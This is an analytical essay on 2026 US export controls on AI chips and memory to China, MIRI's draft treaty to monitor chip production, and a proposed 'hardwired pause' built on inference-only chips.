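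For much of 2026, China's own import policy limited its supply of H200s more than American law did. China could therefore relieve its shortage without American consent. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does not affect the chips already in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in whenever it needs computing power more than it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers.

### The argument over selling finished chips

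Supporters of sales to China say a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei gets fewer customers, less revenue and less help in fixing its own software. Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but Beijing also seems to take the risk of dependence on Nvidia seriously, since it kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted.

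Beijing's response is also the main problem with the argument. If the Chinese government allows H200s only for training and directs other work to Chinese chips, American sales will take few customers from Huawei. The sales will mainly help China with training, the task for which DeepSeek found earlier Ascend chips inadequate.

H200 sales are also unlikely to hurt Huawei while Chinese demand for its chips exceeds what it can make. More H200s might hold down Huawei's prices, but they would not leave it with unsold chips unless imports became much larger.

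Opponents of the sales want to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, and some also object to the particular buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. McGuire, a former US official, called their share of the approvals "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

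Opponents can also point to the ban on HBM sales, because every H200 contains 141 gigabytes of the memory that Huawei is short of. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would hold about 85 million gigabytes. The simplified calculation used earlier puts CXMT's usable HBM for 2026 at 1.44 million stacks, or about 35 million gigabytes at the 24 gigabytes per stack in Huawei's 950DT. Letting those H200s into China would therefore supply more than twice as much HBM as CXMT, China's leading memory maker, could provide for chips finished in 2026. The H200's memory is also HBM3E, which CXMT has struggled to make.

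H200 imports would reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies need from Huawei and let Huawei save its HBM for other customers. A chip designer can't practically remove the memory from an H200 and use it in an Ascend.

Both arguments depend on how many chips China imports. A few tens of thousands would neither make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia nor do much to relieve the memory shortage. Larger sales would do more of both, but the chips would add to China's computing power once installed, whereas Huawei would lose ground only if Chinese buyers kept choosing Nvidia for years. The rules have changed so often that Chinese companies have little reason to rely on that supply lasting, so the case for selling requires American policy to be more stable than it has been.

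### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of such chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting counted. Data centres serving Chinese customers multiplied in South-East Asia. The AI Diffusion Rule might have limited this, but BIS dropped it in May 2025 and took 18 months to issue a replacement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

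In May 2026 BIS confirmed that it still required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026)). The guidance removed a doubt about buying chips but did not clarify the rules on renting them.

Under the rule of 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

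A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips in many separate data centres. That might be enough to answer users' questions, but it would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips could not work together closely.

The rule differs from most supply controls because it also covers chips that are already running. A foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts using its chips to serve Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The United States can therefore reduce China's access to computing power without waiting for a stockpile to run out, although this depends on foreign data centres complying.

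The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Other parts of the government had apparently taken over a policy that BIS had left unsettled.

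The rule is likely to move chips to other customers rather than reduce the number Nvidia makes. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue in 2027. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the rule helps deny chips to China but does not slow AI development worldwide.

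### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

Both the H200 rule and the data centre rule give more work to BIS's few hundred employees. When BIS allowed case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Each application includes claims about American supply, foundry capacity and the buyer's security, and BIS can check few of these claims without the seller's help.

Nvidia's licence applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that House committee chairman Brian Mast called fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Visiting an address is one of the simplest checks available. The licence records do not establish that any chips reached China through either company. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS had failed to enforce its rules.

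Judging by prices, enforcement appears to be partly working. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each. Smugglers were evidently getting some chips through, but buyers would not pay so much if the chips were easy to find.

Under the data centre rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of who owns a data centre's customers. It treats missing information as a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before shipping. This shifts much of the checking to companies, which have little reason to look hard at customers who pay well. Commerce has said that if countries tolerate evasion, it may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List.

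Location tracking could reduce the need for inspectors. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would require tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Neither Nvidia's requirement nor the Act would help much with chips that had already been smuggled, unless those chips could also run the software.

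### The delay before allies follow

The United States can stop exports of its own chipmaking machines immediately, but ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. The American restrictions came in October 2022. Japan's took effect nine months later, in July 2023, and the Netherlands' eleven months later, in September 2023. Both delays were longer than the six months that Patel and colleagues describe as common, and they gave Chinese chipmakers more time to order machines before the restrictions took effect.

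ASML's sales suggest that Chinese chipmakers used that time. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024, although part of the increase came from ASML filling older Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the share fell to 29.1% in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The falling share is weak evidence that controls are working, because Chinese fabs may still be installing machines they bought early and the boom in AI chips has raised ASML's sales elsewhere.

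The delay matters more for machines than it did for HBM, because stockpiled machines stay useful for years. But toolmakers build to order and can't suddenly produce several years' worth of machines, which limits any rush to buy.

The Match Act, also attached to the defence bill, is meant to close the gap. US officials would first negotiate with allies for matching controls. If the talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign companies' machines directly. The Senate version allows 150 days for the talks and up to 90 more in some circumstances. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Chinese companies would have until the end of May 2027, and perhaps until late August, to order more machines. The full 240 days would be about eight times the 29-day grace period before the HBM ban. Chinese companies have also had notice since senators introduced the bill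 in April 2026.

The Netherlands is trying to stop the bill, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in that view, but Chinese toolmakers have gained customers as foreign machines became harder to buy.

Congress has softened the part of the bill that could have worked fastest. The Senate version would have required ASML to get licences to repair machines or update software at certain Chinese fabs, and the US government's policy would have been to refuse them. Eastland reports that companies will now need permission but will not face an outright ban. CXMT's growth after American engineers left in 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of losing ASML's engineers.

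### Whether Congress can make the controls last

BIS can suspend rules that it issued without consulting Congress, so putting controls into law would make them harder to trade away. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were moving to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve their inclusion. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

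The measures could still change before then. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got Congress to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have required Nvidia to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The president could not reverse that ban alone, the way Trump reversed the one on the H20. However, Trump has said he opposes selling Blackwells to China, and the ban would not cover the H200, which his administration did allow. As introduced in the House, the bill would also have given Congress 30 days' notice of some licences and a chance to block them by joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president who wanted the sales could veto such a resolution, so opponents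 would normally need two-thirds of both chambers.

A new fab takes three to five years to reach full production, so eighteen months is also at most half the time needed. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the guaranteed part of the ban would end in mid-2028. If the forecasts for CXMT and Huawei hold, China will be making far more HBM by then, but Huawei's output will still be a small fraction of Nvidia's. China would still have good reason to want Blackwell chips, and the president would again be free to allow their sale.

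## A proposed treaty that would monitor chip production

The US government can lift its controls on China whenever it chooses, and those controls don't limit the growth of American AI companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, draft an agreement that would bind both the United States and China and slow AI everywhere. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to postpone it until developers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

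### The agreement in brief

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Together they would form its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Each of the two countries would also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. An earlier draft relied more on a new international agency, as Scher (2025) explained in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

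The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because it would let developers build stronger models within the limits.

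Each member would have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. If inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so most hobbyists would be unaffected by the limit. That many chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

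Members could impose sanctions on any country that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could attack the facilities involved, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

### What Article VI says about production

Limits on existing chips would soon fail if new ones could reach undeclared sites. Inspectors would therefore follow AI chips from the fab to the data centre under Article VI, monitoring the production of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then testing, packaging and server assembly. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues also want to monitor key inputs such as EUV lithography machines.

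The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer.

| Product | Sales within or between member countries | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Executive Council must agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Authorisation needed |

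"Advanced" here means made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which covers many ordinary products.

Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly than chips because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. They worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The council would have to weigh that risk before approving any sale of machines. It could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth.

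As written, the rule on machines also applies to sales within a country, so each government would have a veto over the other's expansion of chip production. A Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to equip a Chinese fab for AI chips, and TSMC would need Chinese consent to equip its fabs in Arizona.

If inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, the fallback would be a ban on making any new AI chips. The world would then go without new chips for permitted uses, such as running existing models. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that none were making AI chips, but their job would be simpler, because any AI chip leaving a fab would be a violation.

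### Whether inspectors could watch the supply chain

The case for Article VI begins with how few plants make the parts. In the August 2025 talk, Scher guessed that about three factories made all the logic dies for AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that left them. HBM comes almost entirely from three companies. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices, so phone chips from the same fabs could leave freely.

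Three plants is probably too low a count now that TSMC makes AI dies in Arizona and SMIC makes them for Huawei. But inspectors could monitor many more than three. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that made chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

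Chips are harder to inspect than missiles. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors stand at the gates of former missile plants and weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. A tray of dies fits in a car, and Scher and colleagues accept that a chip's outward appearance doesn't reveal what it can do, so chip inspectors would need access to the production floor and its records.

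They would also need to know where one fab ends and the next begins. SemiAnalysis describes two Chinese chipmaking buildings that are joined by a bridge for wafers and in practice operate as one fab. The United States restricts sales to the building that works on AI chips but lets the other import machines because it officially runs only older processes.

The other part of the case is that nobody could copy the supply chain in secret. The builders of a hidden fab would have to bring in about a thousand machines without anyone noticing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new construction and controlling supplies of machines and silicon wafers. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an outside assessment of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no hidden fab could make leading AI chips today. They expect this to change if dangerous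 AI needs fewer or simpler chips, but even then a hidden fab would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

A government that wanted to cheat would do better to divert wafers from a known fab. At the yields assumed earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would take about 1,100 logic wafers and 6,100 HBM wafers. Nikkei put China's output of advanced logic at just under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, so the logic wafers would be about two days' production.

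If inspectors lost track of 1% of that output, the missing wafers would be enough for the cluster in about six months. Accumulating enough HBM would take 20 months if 1% went missing from the 30,000 wafers a month that CXMT is expected to devote to it by the end of 2026. Monitoring memory as well as logic therefore makes cheating harder, unless the cheater is willing to use slower memory made from ordinary DRAM.

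### How long a state would need to make its own chips

Arms control experts use "breakout" for a state's dash to build a banned weapon before others can stop it. For chips, breakout time is how long a state would need to get a useful number of them after deciding to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that building the necessary infrastructure might take "a decade or more", but only if the world had first dismantled its existing chips and supply chain, both of which their draft agreement keeps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, lists the time needed to make AI chips domestically as an open question.

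The fab and memory projects described earlier allow a rough answer. Suppose a useful number of chips is 10,000 H100-equivalents. At half their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. That much computation is 100 times the draft treaty's limit and ten times the level that about 30 models had passed by 2025.

A state with no fabs would take the longest to start producing chips. TSMC took four and a half years to bring its first Arizona fab into volume production, even though it could buy every tool and copy a working process. CXMT took about ten years to start making small amounts of HBM3E, even with foreign designs and machines.

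Under Article VI, a state outside the agreement could not import the machines either. It would have to develop its own lithography, which China has found very difficult despite its large electronics industry. A decade is therefore a reasonable minimum for such a state, and other governments would have years to notice the construction and respond.

A state with working DRAM and logic fabs could break out of the treaty in months. If its AI chip lines were already running under inspection, it could expel the inspectors and keep the output. The first chips from wafers already in production would be finished within weeks. New wafers would take five to eight months, based on the estimates given earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that in 2026 Huawei could make about 10,000 H100-equivalents a month using only Chinese HBM. Even if the state had to start with new wafers, it would have a useful number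 of chips in six to nine months.

Stopping AI chip production in advance would lengthen this delay only if the state also gave up some equipment. Suppose its fabs had switched to phone chips and ordinary DRAM, and inspectors had removed the tools for stacking HBM. The logic fab could switch back without new machines, but the memory maker would have to reinstall its stacking lines. That would take about 14 months at the pace SK Hynix planned for its M15X fab, and production would take another five, for a total of about a year and a half. The state could avoid most of that delay by using ordinary DRAM, as Huawei appears to have done with the 950PR.

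| Starting point | Main task | Time to 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| No fabs and no access to foreign machines | Build the whole industry, including toolmakers | At least ten years |
| DRAM and logic fabs, but no HBM stacking lines | Reinstall stacking tools | About 18 months, or 6 to 9 with slower memory |
| AI chip lines running under inspection | Expel the inspectors | 6 to 9 months from new wafers, less from wafers in production |

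These times assume that other countries do not bomb or sabotage the fabs, and that the state has enough spare parts and materials.

China has everything the second state needs, with CXMT for memory, SMIC for logic dies and firms such as JCET for packaging. South Korea also has both memory and logic fabs. The United States is less self-sufficient, because Micron makes most of its memory abroad and TSMC still flies AI dies from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan and South Korea kept to the agreement, China could probably produce new AI chips on its own territory sooner than the United States could.

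But monitoring production would limit only how quickly a state could add AI chips. A state that already has them could start a banned training run without waiting for a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that owners in China have 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A government could expel the inspectors from its data centres and start training as soon as it had reconnected the machines. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

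Article XV is meant to keep a country from leaving the treaty with its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines intact. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable them in that time. If it complied, it would have to rebuild its fabs, though it would still have its experienced engineers. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

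The proposal mentions stronger measures that are not in the draft treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or require new chips to receive regular approval from several governments. They could also put important data centres in third countries. Any of these would lengthen China's breakout time more than closer inspection of its fabs would.

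### More efficient training and hidden chips

Scher and colleagues say that their plan would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that technical progress could undermine it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in just under six years, a training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would fit on 16, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate they cite.

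In a December 2025 blog post, MIRI suggested that the computing power needed to catch up with an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 a year. If so, after about 19 months, 16 H100-equivalents would be enough to do it. Monitoring fabs would then be of little use, because anyone could buy enough chips legally.

The ban on research is supposed to stop this progress. In the August 2025 talk, Scher called verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points. A few researchers with ordinary computers might find a better method, and they would be much harder to detect than a fab.

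The other large gap is chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are less sure about smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion for data centres that nobody is trying to hide, but they could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried to hide them.

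MIRI points out that hidden chips wear out and become obsolete, so production monitoring should eventually cover most of the useful hardware. That is true if the research ban holds. But if training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, a hidden cluster will become more dangerous even as its chips fail. Efficiency would rise 27-fold in three years, so a cluster that lost half its chips in that time could still do more than 13 times as much effective training as it could at the start.

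Scher and colleagues also assumed that existing AI systems could not do much to advance superintelligence. If they could, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as how developers trained new ones. That judgement dates from August 2025, and negotiators would have to reassess it for the models that exist by then.

### Objections to the plan

In November 2025, MIRI answered the common objection that countries outside the agreement would carry on and overtake its members. It argued that outsiders would lack the chips, because a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The estimate of ten years or more for a state with no fabs supports this. MIRI concedes that research outside the coalition could eventually reduce the number of chips needed, but thinks this would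 take a country with little computing power many years.

The reply doesn't work if China is outside the treaty. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is a hundred times the number used here to define a breakout.

A related weakness is that export controls shared by all members are hard to make robust against a member that later breaks the agreement (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). By then, the member may already have the machines. The draft's stricter rules on equipment address this, but they can only stop a country from adding capacity, and China already has a great deal of it.

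Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits advanced AI poorly, and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Article VI partly avoids that difficulty because inspectors would count every AI chip, whatever its purpose. Scher accepts that AI differs from earlier targets of arms control. The market for the chemicals banned to protect the ozone layer was worth around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025.

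Taiwan's status is a diplomatic obstacle, because the treaty could hardly work without inspectors at TSMC and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

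### If China completes its own supply chain

The United States and its allies could monitor much of today's chip production without asking China. ASML knows where it delivered its machines, TSMC knows whose dies it makes, and the three HBM makers know who buys their stacks. Governments could require these firms to report, and could threaten to cut off customers who refused inspections. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain as a caveat but still consider monitoring "quite feasible".

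That caveat will become more important as China replaces its foreign suppliers. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei and the Chinese state are trying to build domestic capacity at every step, including logic, memory and packaging. Once a Chinese fab can run on Chinese machines, foreign sales records will be little help in working out what it can make, and inspectors will need China's permission to find out. Threats to withhold parts will also be less effective.

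China may not have a complete supply chain for some time. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief said that a 2028 target was not credible for the most advanced chips, because Chinese firms still can't build the most precise machines. To matter for a treaty, however, the supply chain would only have to make enough usable chips, not match TSMC's, and Huawei's slower chips would be good enough.

The treaty would depend on China's continued consent after signing. The Executive Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so China could block a visit to its own fab, just as the United States could block a visit to one in Arizona. Production caps also require unanimous agreement. If China blocked a visit, the United States would have to rely on the routine inspections China still allowed and on its own intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and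 Barten do not model how the two countries would verify each other's compliance.

China would have some reasons to agree and some to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, and the veto over new machines would let Beijing limit American fabs. But the draft bans research into better AI chips and ways of making them, which would leave SMIC several generations behind TSMC while the agreement lasted. Chinese officials might also fear that inspectors would pass on what they learned to the people who write American export controls.

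Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical while manufacturing is concentrated, but that this period is getting shorter. Governments can already monitor fabs and restrict machines. Chips that reliably record or limit their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on human inspectors, but waiting for these chips might delay it until after China had stopped needing foreign suppliers.

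Today's export controls therefore affect what a later treaty could achieve. Restrictions on chipmaking machines delay a second supply chain, while bans on finished chips and HBM may encourage one. A US government that wanted to keep this kind of treaty possible would have reason to prioritize the restrictions on machines.

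## A proposed halt to making chips that can train new models

MIRI's draft treaty keeps a ban on new AI chips as a fallback. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that makes a production halt the main measure. They include William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Under their "hardwired pause", which aims to slow AI everywhere, companies would stop making chips that can train new AI models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones.

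### How the pause would work

Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. At the start, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train models, such as Nvidia's. Inference-only chips, which can run a model but aren't practical for training one, would take time to arrive. Until then, governments would register the existing chips and verify that nobody was training frontier models on them.

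Three of the paper's authors write in Mint that once inference-only chips were available in volume, governments would phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. They suggest keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, transparent research.

The paper covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), another co-author, argues that inference-only chips would be safe even if stolen or smuggled, because no one could use them to build a more capable model.

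### What a halt does to the stock of chips

Suppose the world's AI chips have 100 units of computing power in total, doubling every year. If production stopped completely, the total would stay at 100 instead of reaching 200 after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three.

If governments banned only new wafer starts, the stock would keep growing as before for the five months of production lag, then level off at about 133. Chips also wear out or become too expensive to run. Scher and colleagues put a chip's useful life at "only a few years", and the last column of the table is based on exactly four.

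| Years after the halt | No halt | Production stops at once | Fabs finish wafers already started | Same, with chips retired after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 133 | 129 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 133 | 116 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 133 | 89 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100 | 133 | 36 |

Epoch AI's forecast implies that Nvidia's shipments will grow about 2.1-fold a year, which is close to yearly doubling. If Nvidia's output also doubled in earlier years, 100 units would represent roughly 46 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, twice that year's shipments.

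One year into the halt, the world would have about a third less computing power than it would have had without it, and after three years about a ninth as much. But total computing power would stay above its starting level for more than two and a half years. Supply has grown so quickly that over half the chips are less than a year old, so few would reach retirement age early in the halt.

Faster growth makes both effects stronger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a world that starts with 100 units would have 6,400 after three years without a halt. With a halt, it would still grow to 154.

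A production halt alone would therefore leave plenty of chips for training. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in four to six months. At the average computing power of Nvidia's 2026 chips, 100,000 of them equal about 400,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of the 46 million. For the first few years, the pause would depend on a rule about how people use existing chips.

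### Chips that can run a model but not train it

A chip runs a model by multiplying the numbers that represent a prompt by the model's fixed weights, one layer after another. Training a model also requires the chip to work backwards through the layers, calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. A large training run repeats this many times across thousands of chips, which have to share their results. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict operations required for training, and could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

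It would be hard to stop making chips that can train models while still making chips that run them, because training and inference use mostly the same arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 blog post that described training on Amazon's Inferentia, a chip sold for inference. The paper says designers would have to make future chips particularly inefficient at training. Some existing chips may already be inefficient enough because they carry out operations in an inflexible order.

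The more chips a cheater could use, the less efficient those chips must be at training. If the world replaced its 46 million H100-equivalents with inference-only chips that trained at 1% of normal efficiency, the new chips could still do the training work of 460,000 H100s, about what it took to train Astra. A government that seized a tenth of them would have the equivalent of 46,000 H100s. A hundredfold efficiency penalty would probably deter a company, but a larger one is needed to deter a superpower that could use its whole fleet.

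The most secure option is to build the weights into the circuits, so that nobody can change them. Mint mentions such model-specific chips. The Toronto start-up Taalas has etched Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, into an 815 mm² die, according to *Hardwired*, a newsletter article. Taalas reports that its chip, the HC1, produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Engineers in China are working on the idea too. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), written partly by staff of the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, proposes a related design to save energy.

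Even the HC1 is not completely fixed. It has some ordinary memory for conversations and for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Adapters are not enough to build a new frontier model, but someone could use them to undo a model's safety training. A rule that allowed only approved models would have to cover adapters as well.

### Whether inference-only chips need HBM

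Inference-only chips could do without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but with tradeoffs. The table shows how many units are needed just to hold a model with a trillion weights, assuming one byte per weight in the first four rows. The capacities come from *Hardwired* and from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs.

| Where the weights are | Example | Capacity per unit | Units needed |
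|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Amazon's Trainium3 | 144 GB | 7 |
| Low-power DRAM | Qualcomm's AI200 card | 768 GB | 2 |
| Memory on the logic die | Groq's LPU | 0.23 GB | About 4,350 |
| Memory on a wafer-sized chip | Cerebras's WSE-3 | 44 GB | 23 |
| The circuits themselves | Taalas's HC1 | 8 billion weights | 125 |

Low-power DRAM, as used in Huawei's 950PR, is cheap and holds a lot of data but is slow. Memory on the logic die is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Hardwiring a large model would take many big dies, though a newer process than the 6-nanometre one Taalas used would reduce the number. Each die would also need its own wiring pattern, because it would hold a different part of the model.

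If governments approved only chip designs without HBM, they could stop HBM production altogether, and any new HBM stack would be evidence of cheating. But a chip without HBM isn't necessarily limited to inference. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has no HBM and can train models.

It will be harder to design a chip that processes prompts well but trains models badly, because both tasks need a great deal of arithmetic. *Tools For The Job* reports that chip companies have begun to split inference between two kinds of hardware. Nvidia bought Groq's inference unit for $20 billion in December 2025 and now sells racks in which its own GPUs process the prompt and Groq's chips generate the answer. AMD and Amazon have similar arrangements with Cerebras. In all of these systems, the chips that process the prompt can also train models.

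### How long the changeover would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that inference-only chips were one to four years away, which is similar to Ansari's estimate for chips with built-in limits on their use.

The timelines of start-ups that make inference chips fit the middle of that range or longer. According to FrenchWeb's *OLIX, FRACTILE, ETCHED*, the British company Olix was a little over two years old when it planned to finish its first design by the end of 2026 and deliver systems in 2027. Fractile, founded in 2022, was still raising money in May 2026 to produce its first processors. Both had to design a chip from scratch, whereas Nvidia could adapt one it already makes. But neither has to make its chips resist a government that wants to train models on them, which would take more design and testing.

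A hardwired chip could be much quicker to make once the basic design exists. *AI baked into silicon* reports that Taalas puts a new model on its chip by changing only two of about 100 layers, which takes about two months. Today such a chip soon becomes outdated because developers keep releasing better models. Mint points out that a pause would remove that drawback.

Existing fabs could make the new chips. The HC1 uses a process that TSMC already runs, and a fab can switch between designs on the same process by changing the patterns it prints. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that even older AI chips such as the H200 use the same limited manufacturing capacity as newer ones. Ending production of training-capable chips would free that capacity.

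Designing the new chips would take one to four years, and producing the first wafers another five months. Fabs working at the latest year's rate would then need two years to replace the old stock, since that year's output makes up half of it. Governments therefore could not withdraw all the old chips until about three and a half to six and a half years after the halt, and many would have worn out by then. Replacement would be faster if each new chip did more work than an old one, as Taalas's figures suggest for small models.

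Customers would have no new chips during the design period, but they could use the computing power that developers had been spending on research. In Gan's scenario, a frontier developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. If it stopped capability research, it could spend 95% on customers, slightly more than double. With the chips still arriving from the fabs, the increase would be about 2.8-fold, enough to meet demand for about 18 months if demand doubles every year.

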